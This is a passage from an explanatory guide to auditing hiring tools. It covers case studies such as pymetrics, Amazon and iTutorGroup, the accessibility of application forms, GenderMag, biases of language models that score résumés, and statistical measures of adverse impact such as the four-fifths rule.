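The inspectors also examined how pymetrics handled missing data. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the blanks with the median value for all players. This could misrepresent some groups, because groups often played differently and some had more blanks than others. But when the inspectors filled the blanks in the test data by other methods, the model still met the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile.

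This is good evidence that pymetrics' standard code did what the company said, but much weaker evidence that the tool was fair. Before starting, the inspectors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. They also didn't investigate whether the games measure abilities that matter at work, which they considered outside their expertise. That is a large omission, because a tool that scored people at random would normally pass the four-fifths test on a large sample. Every group would advance at about the same rate, even though the scores would have nothing to do with anyone's ability to do the job.

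The law doesn't necessarily fill this gap. Raghavan and colleagues explain that under US guidelines an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has a disparate impact. So if a vendor keeps its models within the four-fifths rule, its clients have no legal duty to show that the models work.

The test group was another weakness, because it consisted of past players who had chosen to give their sex and race, and they might differ from the people who would apply for a particular job. The company said it rechecked models on real applicants, but the inspectors didn't audit those checks, and Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants at some openings. The inspection also didn't cover customised models, for which clients could change the inputs, the groups tested or the measure of fairness.

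The company funded the inspection through a grant to the university, paid in full before the inspectors delivered their findings. The inspectors published the contract and kept the right to publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. At the company's request, they removed the section on model training from their full report, though the 2021 paper includes a less detailed version. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of good accountability. That seems fair with respect to how openly the inspectors worked, but the agreement excluded some of the most important value choices from the inspection.

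### A learned preference and a written rule

Amazon's abandoned recruiting program shows how a preference can enter a tool without anyone writing it down. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Amazon's team began in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. Each model recognised about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The models learned to give little weight to common skills, such as writing various kinds of code. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges.

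Dastin reports that applicants had submitted the ten years of résumés, but doesn't say whether Amazon had hired those applicants or what it trained the models to predict. Without knowing what the models were trained to predict, an investigator can't tell exactly what went wrong. If they looked for résumés typical of the collection, they could have marked down "women's" just because few women had applied. If they compared successful applicants with rejected ones, they would normally have marked down the word only if applicants who used it had succeeded less often, which would suggest prejudice in the earlier decisions.

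Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but thousands of other terms remained, and the sources said there was no guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said that recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". It is therefore unclear whether the bias kept anyone from being hired.

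The alleged bias in iTutorGroup's hiring software was a written rule. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and the software rejected her automatically. She applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued in 2022. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 (EEOC, 2023). The agency said the software had rejected more than 200 older applicants.

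The law firm Seyfarth notes that the complaint alleged only that the software asked for dates of birth and rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Many news reports nevertheless treated this as a case about artificial intelligence. Such a rule has no target to predict and no training examples. It consists of two age cutoffs, which anyone allowed to read the code could find quickly. An investigator would then ask who set the ages and why the limit was five years lower for women.

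Amazon's models contained no such line. To find a preference that a model has learned, an investigator has to examine the training examples and the terms to which the model gives weight, or change a word in a résumé and see whether the score changes.

### What other vendors have disclosed

Most investigators will have much less to read than the Northeastern team did. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched vendors' websites and found 19 vendors that sold algorithmic assessments, though the published version of the study counts 18. They reviewed every page, report and webinar they could find but didn't request demonstrations, so they may have missed information that vendors gave only to clients.

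Eight of the 19 built assessments from data on a client's own employees. Fourteen gave no information about validation. Fifteen mentioned bias at least in general terms, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own products, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. Some of the claims were hard to check. Knockri, which assessed video interviews, said its AI was unbiased because its database gave it no benchmark of an ideal candidate. But any tool that scores people has to treat some answers as better than others, so the investigator's question about the target still applies. *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a Brookings paper by two of the researchers, concluded that the industry rarely discloses details of its methods.

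These findings are more than seven years old, and vendors' practices may have changed. The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues gives a fuller account of one vendor, pymetrics, than most of those websites did, but its records end in December 2022, four months after another company acquired pymetrics. The researchers had millions of records but couldn't see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they couldn't tell whether it had passed over a less discriminatory model that would have served the client equally well.

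## Inspecting the application form and the recruiter's screen

Vendors disclose little about their models, but an investigator can usually see the application form by starting to apply for an advertised job. The form needs its own inspection because it can turn people away before any model scores them. People who give up halfway never become applicants, so they won't appear in any later comparison of the applicants the tool advanced and those it rejected.

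### Menus and required fields

In 2017 a 70-year-old man complained to Illinois Attorney General Lisa Madigan's office that he couldn't use a résumé-building tool on a job site. According to NPR's *Older Workers Find Age Discrimination Built Right Into Some Job Websites* (2017), users had to pick the year they graduated or got their first job from a menu that went back only to 1980. Someone who left school at 18 in 1979 would have been about 56 in 2017, and Madigan's office thought the menu could exclude anyone over 52.

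The site was ItsMyCareer.com, which dropped the tool. NPR first named Monster.com and later corrected the error. Madigan opened an investigation and contacted six other companies. Their menus offered earlier dates, and some excluded only people over 82. CareerBuilder called its limit an "unfortunate oversight" and fixed it. Indeed changed the earliest year on its menu from 1956 to 1900, though it said people had always been able to type in an earlier date. Madigan also asked for internal documents that might show whether the limits were deliberate, but had received none when NPR published its story.

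A longer menu lets older people finish the form, but it also reveals their age to the employer. The California Code of Regulations addresses both problems by forbidding online applications that require people to enter their age or use menus with age-based cutoff dates, unless age is a genuine requirement of the job. Employers also can't ask when an applicant graduated, according to CalChamber's *Applications for Employment*, a guide for businesses in the state.

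Other menus leave out places. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mentions applicants from the Global South whose universities are missing from a system's database. A required yes-or-no question can also exclude people. One of the 17 job seekers interviewed for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) feared that software would screen out everyone who said they didn't drive. If the warehouse only needs people to arrive by six in the morning, its form can ask about that instead.

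### Screen readers, time limits and video

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. It relies on labels in the page's code. If a developer prints "Date of last job" beside a box without linking the two in the code, a sighted applicant sees what to enter, but the screen reader may announce only an empty text field.

Reuschel, McDonnall and Burton (2023), in *The Accessibility and Usability of Online Job Applications for Screen Reader Users*, tested forms from 30 randomly chosen Fortune 500 companies. Three experienced blind testers attempted each application, using different combinations of screen reader and browser, and met significant barriers. In its summary of the study, Mississippi State University (2025) suggests that vendors offer only accessible components, so that employers can't build an inaccessible form by accident.

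Imteyaz and colleagues cite a finding that only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers can complete applications on their own. The number appears to come from an older test in which 16 blind people made 32 attempts and finished nine without help, so it is a share of attempts rather than of people. Blind and low-vision technology workers quoted in *The Accessibility Paradox* (2025) described spending hours on an application before reaching a step they couldn't complete.

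Time limits can also disadvantage screen-reader users, though not always. Suppose a test allows 20 minutes, and navigating its pages takes a sighted applicant two minutes and a blind applicant eight. The blind applicant has 12 minutes left for the questions, and the sighted applicant has 18. But *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) notes that screen-reader users can read text much faster than people who read by sight, so the investigator has to time real users on the actual test.

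Employers can offer extra time, and CalChamber says online applications in California must include a way to request an accommodation. An applicant who requests one may have to reveal a disability to a stranger deciding whether to hire her. Games can also reveal a disability that she has not chosen to disclose. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) warns that tests or puzzle games that elicit information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry.

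Video requirements create similar difficulties. He and colleagues point out that a fixed time for self-presentation may be too short for someone with a speech impairment. Photographs and recordings also show an applicant's race, age and appearance to people who may not need to know them. The researchers suggest asking employers whether they need such a requirement before they add it. They also propose virtual avatars, but acknowledge that these might reduce trust or make interviews less informative.

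### How the form affects the model

If the menu of universities on a warehouse's application form omits an applicant's and she leaves the field blank, the scoring model may treat her as having no degree. The unfairness comes from the form and the model together, so an engineer who checked only the model would find that it handled the blank correctly.

He and colleagues studied such combinations, starting with applicants' complaints. They collected 216,441 posts from the Reddit forum r/jobs and trained a classifier to find those about fairness in hiring. It flagged 28,567, or about 13%. Two researchers then coded 870 posts by hand. Besides discrimination by race, sex or age, people complained about employers' reactions to their location or appearance, technical faults, and unexplained rejections. Some worried that declining an optional question would count against them.

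The researchers used value-sensitive design to turn these complaints into proposals for algorithms and interfaces. They suggest that developers consider giving employment gaps less weight and that the form let applicants explain unusual records in their own words, though they acknowledge that people might exploit the explanation box.

This is a framework rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show that any proposal makes hiring fairer. The posts can suggest where an investigator should look, but they are weak evidence of what employers did, because job seekers usually couldn't know why they weren't hired.

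One proposal is to measure *input fairness*, meaning who gets into the applicant pool. Suppose 1,000 sighted people and 50 blind people start the warehouse's form, and 800 of the sighted and 14 of the blind finish it. The tool then advances half of those who finished in each group, 400 sighted people and 7 blind people. Among completed applications, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Among people who started the form, the tool advances 40% of the sighted and 14% of the blind, which gives a ratio of 0.35. An employer would need records of abandoned forms to calculate this second ratio, and it will rarely know which of the people who abandoned them were blind.

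### What the recruiter sees

The recruiter's screen is harder to access than the application form, so the investigator may need a demonstration account or an hour sitting with a recruiter. She should start with the vendor's default settings, because many users never change them.

The investigator checks the filters first because they determine which applicants the recruiter sees. If the warehouse's gap filter is on, the investigator can turn it off and see how many applications reappear. A notice such as "312 applications hidden" gives the recruiter a reason to look that she wouldn't have if the screen showed only the remaining applicants.

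When a recruiter doesn't read the whole list of applicants, the default sort order determines whom she reads about. If the list is alphabetical by surname, she may never reach Zhang. Sorting by match score makes the model's ranking decisive, even if nobody set a cutoff score. Sorting by time of arrival favours people who heard about the job early and could fill in the form quickly, though it looks more neutral.

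Colours can exaggerate small differences. Suppose a screen divides applicants at the 50th and 70th percentiles, the usual pymetrics cutoffs, and shows the three bands in red, yellow and green. An applicant at the 69th percentile gets the same colour as one at the 51st and a different colour from one at the 70th. A number such as "87% match" avoids this, but a recruiter may take it for an 87% chance of success when it is only the share of keywords found in the résumé. An investigator can't tell from the screen how far recruiters follow such signals.

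The details at the top of each profile can also affect how evaluators judge candidates. He and colleagues cite work by Leung and colleagues, who found that showing how each candidate had performed on earlier tasks reduced discrimination, while showing how the candidate's group had performed could increase it. The screen should leave out information the evaluator doesn't need, such as that an applicant chose the last interview slot or declined an AI assessment.

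### Walking through the screens

An investigator who just clicks through the form will mostly notice what bothers people like her. A more reliable inspection goes roughly like this:

1. *Choose the tasks.* An applicant might enter her work history, take a test, ask for more time or correct a mistake. A recruiter might choose twenty people to interview, or try to find out why someone scored low.
2. *Choose several users who differ.* For the warehouse these could be a 62-year-old with a foreign diploma, a blind man using a screen reader, and a woman returning to work after two years of caring for her father. For the recruiter's side, the user might be someone with one hour and 2,400 applications.
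3. *Go through every screen as each user, one action at a time.* Where a user relies on special software, the investigator should run that software rather than imagine it.
4. *Write down each assumption about the user as a sentence that could be false.* A required end date for every job assumes that "she remembers when each job ended". A 20-minute limit assumes that "speed on this page reflects speed at work".
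5. *Check each finding with real people.* If the investigator thinks the date field will stop older applicants, she should watch some of them fill it in.

The fourth step makes value choices visible, because someone at the warehouse can then say whether the assumption is reasonable for the job. The last step guards against false alarms and the investigator's own stereotypes.

### GenderMag

GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is a more formal version of this procedure. In *GenderMag* (2016), Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues trace it to an email from a product manager at a company that made software for adjusting hearing aids. In an early trial, company staff who had never used this kind of method found 21 issues in three tasks. But they kept forgetting the user traits they were supposed to consider, so the researchers later wrote reminders into every question.

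The method uses five traits, or *facets*, on which men and women differ on average when they solve problems with software. It gives these traits to invented users called personas. Abby has values more common among women, and Tim has values more common among men:

| Facet | Abby | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for using technology | What it lets her get done | Enjoys it for its own sake |
| Confidence with unfamiliar software | Lower than her peers' | Higher than his peers' |
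| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Tolerates it |
| Gathering information | Collects most of it before acting | Follows the first promising lead |
| Learning new software | Prefers step-by-step instructions | Tinkers, sometimes too much |

Two more personas, Patricia and Patrick, have mixed traits and differ only in gender, as a reminder that traits matter rather than gender. Evaluators can change a persona's job or home town to suit the product, but not its traits.

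The evaluators first write out the ideal sequence of steps for a task and divide it into subgoals. For each subgoal, they ask whether Abby would have thought of it as a step towards her overall goal. For each action, they ask whether she would know what to do and, afterwards, whether she would know she was making progress. They answer yes, no or maybe, give a reason and name the facets involved. *Fixing Inclusivity Bugs for Information Processing Styles and Learning Styles* (2019) defines an *inclusivity bug* as a "no" or "maybe" tied to at least one facet.

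Suppose the warehouse's form leads to a page with only a button marked "Begin assessment". Abby might not know what to do, because she likes to have full information and dislikes risk, and the page doesn't show how long the assessment takes or whether she can pause. Tim would probably press the button. The warehouse could add two lines of explanation, which would help Abby without hindering Tim.

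Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design*, tested whether such fixes work. Two researchers new to the method found ten issues in Microsoft Academic, a search engine for scholarly papers, and the team followed up six. Twenty people then tried either the old or the new design. The researchers counted a failure when someone asked for help or was stuck for a minute. There were 13 failures with the old design and 6 with the new one. The average per person fell from 1.7 to 0.6 for women and from 0.8 to 0.6 for men, so the gap between them disappeared.

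This is encouraging, but only ten people used each version, and one redesign accounts for four of the seven failures avoided. The study also had no comparison with an ordinary usability review, which might have found the same problems. Every problem the team checked tripped up at least one person, but in a quarter of cases the people who failed didn't have the trait the evaluators had predicted.

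GenderMag's gendered personas risk encouraging the stereotypes the method is meant to prevent. The test with real users eases this concern somewhat, since only three of the twenty participants matched Abby or Tim on all five facets. A careful evaluator would therefore treat the personas as the ends of a range. Burnett and colleagues accept that the five facets leave out other important differences and that the repeated questions can become tedious. The results also depend on the chosen tasks, so evaluators who leave out "ask for an accommodation" will not discover that the link for it is broken.

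GenderMag's largest gap for hiring is that it doesn't address age, race, income or bias in an algorithm. Abby is 24 in the Microsoft version, so she would have had no trouble with a menu that starts in 1980. *From GenderMag to InclusiveMag* (2019) generalised the approach so that researchers could build similar methods for other differences. Eight now exist, including versions for age and socioeconomic status, according to *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag* (Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026).

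Afroz and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to automate much of this method. They tested it on seven products against the results of people applying the method by hand. Its precision, the share of flagged problems that were correct, averaged 90–99%, and it found 82–89% of the problems that people had identified. The tool may save labour, but an investigator would still have to check its findings with applicants.

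### When a language model reads the applications

When an employer uses a language model to assess résumés, the *decision interface* is the form of judgment the employer requests from the model, such as a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how much this choice matters.

In one study, researchers took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market and used a language model to write a basic résumé for each, containing only the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, in every combination. This produced 15 versions per job and 210 résumés in all. Human experts agreed with the intended order of stronger and weaker résumés in about 80% of comparisons. Four models judged each résumé 20 times.

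The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average judgment fell after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | Scale of 1 to 5 | Score of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Scores generally separated stronger from weaker applicants better than yes-or-no answers did, but there were exceptions. When the researchers removed only one qualification, DeepSeek's average score fell for 13 jobs on the five-point scale and for 11 on the 100-point scale. The comparison also somewhat favours scores, because any drop in the average counted, however small, and a finer scale can register smaller drops. Still, Nemotron shortlisted applicants for most jobs as often as before, even when they lacked three qualifications the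 employer had called essential.

An employer that uses scores still needs a cutoff. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. An applicant with a score of 60 would pass with two models and fail with two. The researchers recommend testing the chosen model on the actual job before setting a cutoff.

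They also tried a *rubric*, which records whether the résumé shows each qualification. It is the easiest interface for a recruiter to check, because she can look for each qualification herself. But the models' reliability varied widely. DeepSeek detected 87% of the removed qualifications, while MiniMax detected only 26%.

Names had little overall effect. Surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes made no statistically significant difference to scores or shortlisting. In a separate test of first names associated with five ethnic groups, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29 significant ones. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's summary of "little or no bias" understates the differences in Nemotron's scores.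 Roy and colleagues caution that finding no significant difference doesn't prove a model neutral.

The effect of list order was clearer. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the models chose the best one most often when it was last, and less often the nearer it was to the top.

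The order of the résumés could cause serious errors in a system with two stages. Suppose one program sorts applicants from best to worst and passes the top four to a language model, which picks one. The best applicant is then listed first, which is the worst position. An employer can run all 24 possible orders of four résumés and combine the results, as the researchers did. Ten résumés have more than 3.6 million orders, so the employer would have to use a random sample or have the model score each résumé separately.

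## Choosing a measure of bias

Inspecting a tool's design and screens can suggest who might lose out, but an investigator has to look at the tool's results to learn whether anyone does. She should choose a measure of bias before seeing those results, because a tool can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most favorable results.

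### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the number of its applicants that the tool advances, divided by the number who applied. Its *impact ratio* compares that rate with the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in which US federal agencies said they would generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only against American Indians.

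An investigator who uses ready-made software should check which group's rate it divides by. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how computer scientists turned the rule into a formula that divides by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate. Suppose most applicants are men, and a tool advances 40% of the men and 60% of the women. Under the Guidelines, the men's ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which indicates adverse impact. The formula gives 60/40, or 1.5, so the software would not flag the disparity.

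The investigator also has to decide whom to count. People who voluntarily withdraw no longer count as applicants under the agencies' guidance. The Guidelines don't apply to age or disability, though an investigator can calculate the same ratio for older and younger applicants.

She should also calculate the ratio for the tool's own stage. The agencies start with the whole hiring process and usually look at single stages only if the overall result shows adverse impact. A tool that disadvantages women could therefore escape notice if a later round of interviews favours them. If the tool only gives scores, calculating a selection rate requires a cutoff, and New York City's law on hiring tools uses the median score.

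### Whether chance could explain the gap

Even a tool that gives two groups the same chance will rarely advance exactly the same share of each. The usual check is a two-sample *z*-test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *s* is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator estimates the gap that chance alone typically produces. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if *z* is at least 1.96. If both groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap that wide in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

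The ratio and the test can disagree:

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.5 |

The smaller pool fails the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap that wide about 12% of the time, and advancing one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8. The larger pool just passes, yet chance would produce its gap less than once in 100,000 tries.

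Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap isn't significant. A smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a hundred women losing their chance surely matters in practice. In their study of pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues required both a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* of at least 1.96, so neither pool in the table would count. This stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses cases like the second pool.

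### Small samples and intersecting groups

With very few applicants, one hiring decision can reverse the result. The EEOC's guidance describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate, 20% against 18.75%. Under the guidance, agencies wouldn't assume adverse impact from such figures alone, but they would if the lower rate continued over time.

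A significance test has the opposite weakness in small samples, where it can miss a large, real difference. Suppose 30 men and 30 women apply, and the tool advances 15 of the men. The gap is significant only if the tool advances 7 or fewer women, a ratio of at most 0.47. The agencies gave this weakness as their reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small sample is therefore hardly evidence of fairness. An investigator can get a larger sample by waiting for more applications or by pooling several openings, though pooling may hide differences between the openings.

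Small samples are the main obstacle to checking combinations of race and sex. Among 400 applicants there may be only 20 Black women, too few for a firm conclusion. The EEOC's guidance doesn't require employers to compare such subgroups, reasoning that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup. An investigator should compare them anyway, because the tool in the earlier example passed by race and by sex but still disadvantaged Black women.

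More comparisons also mean more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, twenty comparisons will produce one false alarm on average, even if the tool treats everybody alike. Bommasani and colleagues, who tested hundreds of openings, used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

### Taking qualifications into account

Selection rates count who advances, whether or not they can do the job. Suppose for now that an investigator knows which applicants are qualified. She can then compare groups on three other measures:

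- The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of qualified applicants that the tool advances.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants that the tool advances.
- *Precision* is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified.

In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool screens two groups of 100 applicants each. Fifty people in group A are qualified, and 30 in group B are. The tool advances 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups.

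| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants advanced | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| All applicants advanced | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

The tool's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same for both groups, so a qualified person has the same chance of being recommended in either group. But the impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, and the people recommended from group B are less likely to be qualified than those from group A.

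Correcting one of these differences makes another worse. To raise precision in group B to 80% while still advancing 24 qualified people, the tool could advance only 6 unqualified ones. It would then advance 30 people in all, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.60. To equalise the selection rates, the tool could advance 50 people from group B, but only 30 people in that group are qualified, so precision there could not exceed 60%.

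### Why the measures conflict

A better algorithm wouldn't remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The tool advances a share *bt* of the group who are qualified and a share (1 − *b*)*f* who are not. For every unqualified person it advances, the number of qualified people is therefore

[*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*t* / *f*].

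This is 1 × 4, or 4, in group A and 3/7 × 4, or about 1.7, in group B. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the second bracket is also the same, so precision can be equal only if *b* is equal too.

If two groups differ in the share of people who are qualified, no tool can give them equal true-positive rates, equal false-positive rates and equal precision at once. This impossibility result holds for any tool that advances at least some qualified and some unqualified people. A tool that never advanced an unqualified applicant could meet all three conditions, because its precision would be 100% in every group, but employers can't expect that of a résumé screen.

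Requiring equal selection rates creates another conflict. A group's selection rate is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*, or *f* + *b*(*t* − *f*). If *t* and *f* are equal across groups but *b* is not, the selection rates can match only when *t* equals *f*. The tool would then be useless, because it would advance unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. Even a perfect tool would advance 50% of group A and 30% of group B. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) also discusses how the best-known measures of fairness can conflict.

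The result concerns exact equality, though, so a vendor can't use it to excuse every gap. If 48% of group B were qualified, the same tool would have an impact ratio of 0.98 and a precision of 79% for that group. Few people would call that unfair. The conflict becomes serious only when the share of qualified applicants differs a lot between the groups, and an investigator should ask for evidence of that difference.

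### What each measure assumes

People usually prefer one measure over another because of what they believe about the groups or about whose interests matter most. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) examines beliefs of this kind that underlie four common tests.

Equal selection rates are a natural standard for someone who believes the groups are equally able, or that any difference between them comes from an injustice the employer shouldn't pass on. If the groups differ in a way that matters on the job, the standard may require the employer to turn away qualified people from one group and interview unqualified people from another.

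Equal true-positive rates suit someone who thinks qualified people deserve the same chance regardless of group. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), a study of résumé scoring, compared groups on recall (the true-positive rate) as well as selection rates, because recall also reflects the tool's usefulness.

False-positive rates matter less in hiring than in fields like criminal justice, where a false positive can keep an innocent person in jail. Few applicants object to getting an interview they weren't qualified for. The rates still matter because interviews are limited, and if unqualified men get them twice as often as unqualified women, the tool is treating men more leniently.

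Equal precision mainly serves the recruiter, who wants a recommendation to mean the same thing for everyone. It can also protect applicants, because a recruiter who notices that recommended people from group B do worse may start to distrust all of them, including the 24 who are qualified.

Choosing a measure of bias, like choosing a cutoff, is a value judgment, because no calculation can determine which of these concerns should come first.

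### When the record of who is qualified is biased

So far we have assumed that the investigator knows who was qualified. In practice she has only a record, such as supervisors' ratings, which may reflect prejudice.

Suppose 50 people in group B can do the job, as in group A, but the employer has recorded only 30 of them as qualified. The tool advances 24 of those 30. It also advances 14 of the 70 people recorded as unqualified, or 20%. At the same rate, it advances 4 of the 20 able people among those 70. In total, it advances 28 of the 50 able people in group B, or 56%, compared with 80% in group A. But the recorded figures are still the same as in the table above, so the true-positive rates calculated from them are equal.

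The investigator can't calculate from these records whether group B is less qualified or the employer has underrated it. She needs other evidence, such as work samples that people grade without knowing who produced them. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends comparing selection rates when the records are untrustworthy, because selection rates don't depend on them, but warns that this comparison is misleading when the groups really differ.

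The record is also usually incomplete, because an employer can see how the people it hired performed but not how the people it rejected would have. It can estimate precision among its hires, but estimating true-positive and false-positive rates requires guessing about everyone else. Calculating selection rates requires only a list of who applied and who advanced, which is partly why most audits use them.

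### Whether the score predicts job performance

If a tool advances one group less often, an investigator will want to know whether its scores have anything to do with the job. This is the question of *validity*, and the Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

- *Criterion-related* evidence shows that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance. The warehouse could compare applicants' scores with how accurately those it hired later packed orders.
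- *Content* evidence shows that a test is representative of the work. A forklift driver might drive a forklift.
- *Construct* evidence shows that a test measures a trait, such as attention, and that this trait matters for the job.

The evidence also has to support the way the employer uses the score. The Guidelines note that evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify a ranking. Suppose warehouse staff must lift 20 kilograms. A lifting test can identify those who can't, but it doesn't follow that someone who lifts 60 will do the job better than someone who lifts 40. If men on average lift more, ranking by strength will put women at a disadvantage for no good reason.

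Validity doesn't guarantee fairness. If a criterion-related study measures performance by prejudiced ratings, a model that reproduces the prejudice will look valid. A tool may also predict performance well for the majority but badly for a group too small to have much effect on the overall correlation. An investigator should check how the study measured performance and, if each group is large enough, whether the scores predict it within each group.

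### Whether another tool would do as well

Even a valid tool may exclude more people than necessary. Under Title VII, an employer can justify a practice that has a disparate impact and still lose if the person suing shows that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

For software, the alternative may be another version of the same model. Suppose the warehouse's vendor trains two versions. Each recommends 100 people, of whom 70 would do well, but the first has an impact ratio of 0.72 and the second 0.86. The second is a *less discriminatory alternative*, and there is little reason to use the first.

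The choice is harder if only 68 of the second model's 100 would do well. The Guidelines tell employers to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid", and 68 might be close enough to 70 to qualify. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the alternative must be equally effective, counting cost and other burdens, so a slightly less accurate or more expensive model wouldn't qualify. On that reading, an employer could keep a model with a large disparity for a very small gain.

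A developer who trains 200 models and keeps the one with the best impact ratio should test that model again on new data. With that many models to choose from, the best ratio may be partly due to luck.

### Objections to the four-fifths rule

Lawyers and computer scientists have criticised the four-fifths rule for decades. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They also call it crude, because it often flags practices that don't need further scrutiny and misses others that do. Watkins and colleagues add that an employer can fail it and still win in court, or pass it and still lose, and that judges give more weight to significance tests.

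The agencies can fairly reply that they never meant the four-fifths rule to define discrimination. The EEOC's guidance describes it as a practical way to keep enforcement agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, and says it does not tolerate discrimination of up to 20%. The criticism applies better to people who treat a ratio of 0.8 as a pass mark. *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation for the Fairlearn fairness toolkit, warns users about misusing the rule.

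A more basic problem is that the ratio depends heavily on how selective the tool is. If a tool advances at least 80% of every group, no impact ratio can fall below 0.8. In a hypothetical example from the EEOC's guidance, a policy against arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The selection rates of 90% and 96% give a passing ratio of 0.94, although Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact anyway. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5%, by contrast, fail the four-fifths rule even though they differ by only one person in 200. An investigator can guard against both problems by also reporting rejection rates and the number of people affected.

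Replacing the rule with a significance test would create a different problem, because with enough applicants the test detects gaps too small to matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% give a *z* of about 2.2, which is statistically significant. An audit should report both the ratio, which measures how large the gap is, and the test result, which measures how easily chance could explain it.

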